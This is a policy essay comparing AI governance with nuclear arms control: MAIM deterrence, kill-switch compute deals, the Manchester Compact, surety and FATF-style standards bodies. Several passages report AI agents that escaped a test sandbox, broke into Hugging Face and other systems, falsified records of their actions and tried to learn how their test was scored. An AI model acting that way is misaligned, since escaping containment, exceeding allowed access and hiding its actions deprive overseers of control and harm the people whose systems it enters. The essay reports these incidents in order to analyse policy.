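In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold raised the broader problem that governments can watch chips and data centres, but new algorithms may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised American officials partly because it needed much less computing power than comparable American models. Development is also spread across many companies and sites. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or attack by mistake after seeing a rival buy chips for ordinary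 business.

Some invented numbers show how common mistakes could be. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 percent of the years when it is, and in 10 percent of the years when it is not. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent.

Two out of three alarms would be false, but leaders might still attack. If *W* is the harm from an attack and *D* is the harm from being dominated, attacking makes sense whenever 0.32*D* is greater than *W*, which means leaders consider domination more than about three times as bad as the war they might start. Over ten years without any breakthrough, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 65 percent.

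Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM would at least give rivals a reason to accept inspections. That is a fair defence against someone who proposes an unrestricted race, but it does not explain how to get through the period before inspections start. Better protection against sabotage could make that period more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone.

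The attacks might also come too late or achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one made before the sabotage. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. Mazarr, of RAND, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that a country that reached superintelligence first could prevent the attack.

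As with the 1946 plan, states have to discover a rival's breakout and respond before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research would need months or years to produce superintelligence, while Abecassis takes seriously the possibility that the research would move too fast for anyone to react. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival, because it could make the rival spend money on protection, steer it away from the riskiest methods and lead it to reveal its intentions. These benefits fall well short of the promise to deter every rival from trying.

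Delaney reviewed the debate in December 2025 and estimated the chances of each step, taking China as the country that feels threatened. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 percent.

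He doubts this partly because even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every nuclear weapon in a large arsenal. If dozens of warheads survived, China could still retaliate and would have less need to attack data centres.

Mazarr would build on that kind of security. He proposes that the United States and China watch each other closely, keep up in AI, make their societies harder to damage and promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants data centres hidden, dispersed and defended, the opposite of what MAIM requires. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, likewise recommends preparing for whatever course AI takes instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

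The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small advances, uneven across fields, so that no single moment would justify a war. If he is right, his approach is clearly safer. If automated research led to an overwhelming advantage within months, resilience might not be enough, and governments would be tempted to attack, as Hendrycks and his colleagues describe, whether or not anyone had endorsed MAIM.

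### Mutually assured compute destruction

Daniel Kokotajlo proposes a deal between the United States and China that includes a version of MAIM both sides would agree to in advance. In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, the main scenario in *AI 2040* (2026), the two countries make the deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, computing power built after the deal would be destroyed if the deal collapsed, for instance by kill switches that the rival controls.

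Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* calls this a version of MAIM, but the threat has a different purpose. Under MAIM, a government attacks because it believes a rival is about to succeed. Under *Plan A*, the threat discourages both governments from breaking an agreement they have already signed, and each knows beforehand what will happen if it does. Public research would also make a secret breakthrough less likely. Because it would publish capabilities along with safety methods, governments would not have to decide which safety methods to share.

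The deal itself creates the need for such a threat. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than one that started without it. Someone who already thinks an uncontrolled race is 99 percent likely to end in extinction has little to lose by trying the deal, but for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects a shortage of computing power to keep progress gradual, a failed deal could cause a dangerous race that would not otherwise have happened.

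Destroying the new chips would remove only part of the danger, because research published in the meantime would still let the remaining chips do more than they could before the deal.

It might not treat both countries equally, either. Suppose the United States has 60 units of computing power when the deal begins and China has 20, and that they later have 300 and 200. The American advantage has fallen from 3:1 to 1.5:1. If the deal collapses and both lose everything they added, the advantage returns to 3:1, so the United States would have less to fear from a collapse, and China would probably want the older chips included. Both governments would also have to trust the kill switches. A fault or a hacker could destroy data centres that both economies depended on, the kind of accident that locks on nuclear weapons were meant to prevent.

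### The Manchester Compact

A British proposal is much less demanding. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which is to be a main aim of Britain's G20 presidency. The G20 is a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

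Burnham was acting on a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that no reliable evidence showed that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He also pointed to a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said had used AI. Investigators had not established who was responsible.

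The four principles would not limit anyone's computing power or stop a training run, so the compact is closer to the hotline than to SALT. Fujimoto and Benz would call it a confidence-building measure, which lowers risk through openness instead of agreed limits. They think the time for stricter AI arms control may not have come. The promise to report incidents is the most useful part of the compact. AI agents have already broken into outside systems without their developers intending it. If one entered a Chinese government network, a quick message from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident and not the first step of a sabotage campaign. Sending that message quickly would require a direct channel between governments, staffed by officials at both ends, as well as a duty to publish reports.

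Agreement on AI will take longer than it did after the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a hotline within eight months. The Manchester summit is due on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until then to act.

The G20's record gives some reason to expect that rival governments could agree on a text about AI, but less reason to expect that it would change much. G20 members adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019. Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, studied 71 of the group's official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that those dealing with AI governance never mentioned a race or rivalry. He takes this as a sign of real cooperation. But the race continued throughout, so it may equally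 show how easy it is to agree on non-binding wording.

American support is also uncertain. In September 2026 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He might still accept an incident channel, because it would not slow American companies or require them to reveal how they train their models. Burnham has separately offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. If that offer extends to China, the institute could start with simple methods that Chinese developers could adopt without showing anyone their models, such as access rules for model weights.

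## Differences between AI and the bomb that affect every comparison

AI differs from nuclear weapons in five ways that affect any lesson governments draw from nuclear history. The differences are in who builds the technology, how useful it is in civilian life, how visible its dangers are, whether its military value levels off, and whether it can act against its owner's wishes.

### Company heads and "surety"

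The American government started the Manhattan Project and owned the results, while companies such as DuPont, which ran Hanford, worked under contract. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and the related technical information (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). The government has no such position in AI. *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (Pyzyk, 2026) describes the government as "on the outside looking in" because it played no meaningful part in building the leading commercial systems.

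*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares who makes the most dangerous decisions about nuclear weapons and AI. Only the president can order an American nuclear launch, while the head of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic decides whether to release a new model. Gibbons finds both arrangements worrying, but a president at least has to win elections and can face impeachment, removal under the 25th Amendment, or officers who refuse an unlawful order. Company heads have no democratic mandate and answer to investors.

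The release of an AI model is easier to supervise than a nuclear launch because a company can wait weeks for an outside test, while a president may have only minutes to respond to an attack.

Gibbons also applies the Pentagon's idea of "surety", the duty to keep nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control, so that nobody can steal or accidentally launch them. AI companies earn money by distributing their models widely, which works against this duty. They have taken some precautions, such as first giving Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted organisations that could use it to fix security flaws. But Gibbons thinks that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they need the same surety as nuclear weapons, and doubts that this is possible.

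State ownership of AI would not guarantee security or accountability. The American government once left some of its nuclear weapons in Europe poorly guarded, and Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 after a largely secret debate. A private owner can also refuse a government's demands. Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract in a dispute over the use of its models for lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labeled the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that courts have found unlawful. Whether Anthropic's refusal was a useful check or a private company overruling elected officials depends partly on one's view of those uses.

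Governments that leave AI in private hands will have to impose a duty of surety by law. Heads of AI companies have proposed ways to do this. According to Tech Policy Press, Dario Amodei's mid-2026 plan is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside testers would check every model above a compute threshold for four risks, and the government could block a model's release. Demis Hassabis proposed an industry-funded body like FINRA, which regulates American securities firms.

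Controlling releases would not be enough, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wrote in Fortune (2026) that outsiders should have some view of how companies use AI internally to build more capable AI. She suggested borrowing the idea of "resident examiners", who work inside large banks. Examiners inside AI companies could see a problem before the company decided whether to announce it, though they would need enough expertise not to rely on the staff they were checking.

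### What restraint would cost

International control of uranium would have displaced little business in 1946, but AI is already a large industry. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put private investment in AI in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. The Manhattan Project cost $1.89 billion, very roughly $35 billion at 2025 prices, so American investors put about eight times as much into AI in 2025 alone.

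Civilian and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Klyman and Piliero point out in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which can run reactors on supplied fuel without enriching uranium themselves. An AI model has no setting that allows help with peaceful chemistry but blocks help with a nerve agent. The nuclear separation is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest, because the same plants can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, but a country that buys reactor fuel does not need such a plant.

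Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where inspectors would have to look so deeply into military and economic secrets that governments would not let them in. They suggest an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would make military systems recognisable through watermarks, distinct hardware or special safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. The cartel could help with AI-enabled weapons, but it would not help if the danger came from a civilian model that its developer could not control.

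A country can restrain AI without giving it up, though. Suppose AI is worth $300 billion a year to a country, and that value would grow by 30 percent a year. The country would gain $390 billion next year and $507 billion the year after, or $897 billion in total. A complete ban would cost it the full amount, while a freeze at today's level would cost $297 billion, or less if businesses kept finding new uses for existing models. The estimate leaves out discoveries, such as new medicines, that might need more capable models.

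Governments would keep more of AI's benefits by limiting only the largest training runs or automated AI research. Even a narrow limit would face more resistance than the consultants of 1946 had reason to expect, because investors have already paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

### Break-ins instead of a Hiroshima

Everyone who discussed atomic energy in 1946 had seen what a bomb could do to a city. Vermeer adds that photographs of hydrogen bomb tests and the Chernobyl accident later strengthened public fear of nuclear technology, and that AI may never acquire a similar reputation. He also found scenarios of an AI catastrophe less detailed than those of a nuclear war.

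The break-ins of 2026 are the closest candidates for a warning event. In July, in what it thought was an isolated environment, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents set up a message board, found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Gibbons puts the traffic at more than 70,000 messages and files, and calls the episode a failure of surety by OpenAI's staff.

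Trager (2026) reports in Foreign Affairs that agents from developers besides OpenAI, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Tencent, have hacked their own developers, outside businesses or governments.

In response to these events, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training of their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. But nobody died, and the Foreign Affairs critique was probably right that the incidents were unlikely to sustain political pressure.

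Many people are worried anyway. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September, one of five surveys compared by Our World in Data, found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Results like these make it somewhat safer for politicians to act, but they don't measure how much people would give up for restraint, or whether they would accept it if China did not reciprocate.

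AI might also cause great harm without any single event that everyone recognises. *Today's AI Threat*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares the threat more to nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems, than to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. Its examples include disinformation and growing distrust. A government that waits for an event like Hiroshima before acting might therefore allow years of serious damage.

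Even Hiroshima did not produce an agreement on control, so governments should not rely on a shock to settle their policy. They could instead decide in advance which kinds of incident a company must report, and which require it to stop a test or pause training. Under such a rule, the Hugging Face attack would have had the same legal consequences whether or not the public was frightened.

### Whether a lead in AI stops being useful

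Mutual vulnerability meant that extra warheads added little security, which eventually made limits easier to accept. Klyman and Piliero write that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, offers advantages that "don't plateau." Each better model might make a country richer, improve its intelligence gathering and weapons, and speed up work on the next model.

James Fearon, writing in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, replies that AI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. A country planning to disarm a nuclear rival could not rehearse the attack in the real world. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver warheads.

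The arithmetic favours Fearon. Suppose the rival has 500 warheads and the attacker, using superior AI, can stop each of them with a probability of 99 percent. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping them all is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent,

and on average five get through. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping every warhead, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98 percent for each one. But the outcomes might not be independent, since a single cyberattack on the rival's command system could disable many warheads at once. Disconnecting systems and giving submarines separate means of launching would reduce this danger.

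If Fearon is right, the military value of a lead in AI is limited, even if its economic value is not, because no lead would make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed country. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, adds that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly thought a rival was about to neutralise its arsenal might still attack.

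Governments therefore have reason to protect nuclear command systems from AI-assisted attack and to show rivals that their own deterrents will survive. They should not wait to do this until further AI progress brings as little advantage as extra missiles did by 1972. A lead in AI research or industry may never lose its value that way, and if it does, the dangerous systems may already exist.

### A technology that can act against its owner

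An AI agent chooses intermediate steps towards a goal and may choose some that its owner would forbid, whereas an atomic bomb could explode by accident but could not plan. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that the case for racing assumes that the winner will be able to control what it builds.

A simple model shows why this could give rivals a stronger shared interest than they had in 1946. Let *p* be a government's chance of winning a race to superintelligence, and *q* the chance that the winner loses control of it. Winning and keeping control scores 1, a rival's doing so scores −1, loss of control scores −*D* for everyone, and an agreement to stop scores 0. Racing is then worth

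(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1) − *qD*.

If the government thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning the race and that losing control of the AI would be ten times as bad as losing the race, it should prefer an agreement to stop when *q*, the chance of losing control, is above about 4.8 percent. In 1946 *q* was zero because the bomb could not take control from its owner, so a country confident of staying ahead did not have this reason to give up its lead.

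The model supports stopping together but not stopping alone. If the rival would race regardless, a government that stops gets −(1 − *q*) − *qD*, which is worse than racing if the government has any chance of winning. Stopping alone makes sense only if it lowers *q* enough, for example by giving the rival time to be more careful. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly argues that fear of falling behind defeats proposals for a conditional pause. It asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was honouring it.

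Leaders would also have to believe that *q* is high. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that it is not zero. Trager writes that the agents knew OpenAI would disapprove and found ways to falsify records of their actions. But METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored, so they were not pursuing a larger aim of their own. A leader could reasonably treat a reckless attempt to do well on a test as an engineering fault that better training would fix, and keep racing.

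Evidence that both governments can check for themselves would help most. MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks* proposes treating the renewed talks between Washington and Beijing as a technical exchange, not an arms control negotiation. Experts would compare testing methods, including "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. If American researchers found a way to reveal hidden misbehaviour, Chinese researchers could try it on Chinese models instead of trusting the Americans' results. Tencent has had break-ins too, so Chinese officials have their own cases to examine.

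### Precedents outside nuclear history

Klyman and Piliero conclude that these differences matter more than the similarities. They would try to regulate what governments do with AI, since they expect advanced models to spread anyway, and they take this approach from three agreements:

- In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the means. Klyman and Piliero want a similar pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations.
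- The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 restricted dangerous manoeuvres and required notice of them, but did not limit the ships themselves. Governments could give notice of dangerous AI incidents or of large training runs.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. A similar rule for AI would give governments a reason to supervise their developers.

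The second and third rules would have been useful in 2026. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Under such rules, the United States would have had to tell Australia promptly and accept responsibility for the breach. The 2015 pledge is a weaker precedent, because American officials accused China of breaking it within a few years. Rules about conduct also restrain only people who can control their AI.

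Michael Vermeer, of the RAND Corporation, thinks different kinds of AI may need different precedents. He gives conditions under which a nuclear-style regime would fit, and the table applies them to AI in late 2026.

| Vermeer's condition | Training the most capable models | Copying and using existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious risk of broad harm | Plausible, and the main reason for proposing limits | Depends on the model |
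| High cost of acquiring and using it | Yes, because training needs thousands of advanced chips | Usually no |
| Physical assets that governments can monitor | Yes, large data centres and chips | Few |
| Agreement on which risks to avoid | Partial | Partial |

An IAEA for AI might therefore work for frontier training, if governments agreed on the danger, but not for every use of AI. Vermeer adds that such a body should assure countries of a share in AI's benefits, so they have less reason to build their own.

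For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer looks to genetic engineering. In the 1970s scientists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, until they understood the risks. About 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on restrictions under which work could resume. Laboratories everywhere observed the pause, according to Vermeer, but the researchers were a fairly small community with a shared view of the risks. AI has no comparable agreement, and many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause ignored it.

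Controls on freely available model weights could fail in much the same way as US export controls on encryption, by burdening ordinary users more than the people they were meant to stop. The US government classified strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export until the late 1990s. Determined foreign users obtained them anyway, American software firms lost sales, and products that supported weaker "export-grade" encryption were left with security flaws that persisted for decades.

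In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) rejects the search for a precedent altogether. He argues that people facing uncertainty choose historical comparisons with reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that the two sides managed. This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes survival as proof that the system worked. It applies less to Vermeer, whose encryption example ended in failure.

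### Trager's standards body

In 2024 Robert Trager of Oxford University and other researchers judged a club modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty the most feasible option for AI. Trager sees little hope at present of a binding US-Chinese treaty on the pace of AI development, so in December 2026 he proposed an alternative that governments could set up faster. It is modelled on the bodies that set standards for civil aviation, shipping and finance. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already suggested a similar role for an AI organisation.

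The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering and terrorist financing, is his main example. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7 group of rich democracies, not with a treaty. It reviews whether each country's laws and regulators are effective, rather than inspecting banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Members must apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries, and many banks stop doing business there. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

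An AI body could work in four steps:

1. Members would agree on standards, such as outside safety tests, a ban on deploying models that pose serious biological risks, and strict supervision of recursive self-improvement.
2. Each member would write the standards into its own law.
3. The body would certify countries that complied and identify those that did not, using public laws and information from developers and companies that supply computing power.
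4. Members could refuse to trade AI products, chips or chipmaking equipment with countries that failed.

Trager thinks governments could set this up within months, and that Washington and Beijing would probably join if their trading partners did. The Netherlands, for instance, could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. LaForge and Orr (2026), in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could also apply pressure by making access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits.

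The threat is less certain to work on the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. A bank needs other banks to move dollars, but countries that shut out American and Chinese AI would themselves lose access to the best models. The United States already restricts chip and equipment sales to China, so China would have less to lose from a blacklist than a country that faces no such restrictions. The body could offer China better access in return for compliance, but only if Washington relaxed its controls.

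The FATF also relies on banks to notice suspicious transactions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer using its own data centre may not deal with any comparable intermediary. Reading a country's laws would show whether companies had to report incidents, but not whether the government was exempting a secret project. Trager's body would therefore be more useful against careless companies than against a government determined to cheat. The break-ins of 2026 appear to have been caused by carelessness, so the proposal is worth trying even without a way to stop governments from cheating.

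### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give more weight to preparing society for AI than to controlling who builds it. They expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to improve quickly, but think that people and organisations will adapt more slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI affects society. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

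A country can improve its resilience without a rival's consent, which is an advantage over every nuclear-style scheme. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent that escaped from a test. Resilience measures also remain useful if forecasts of superintelligence prove wrong. Countries had much less scope to build resilience against nuclear weapons, because no preparation could protect a city from a direct hit.

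But defences take time to build, and Trager reports that some of the OpenAI agents found software flaws faster than any human could. Defenders can use AI to find the same flaws, but a hospital or water company still has to install the repairs. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. If it quickly did, organisations might have too little time to adapt, and a government that considered this likely would want limits on training as well.
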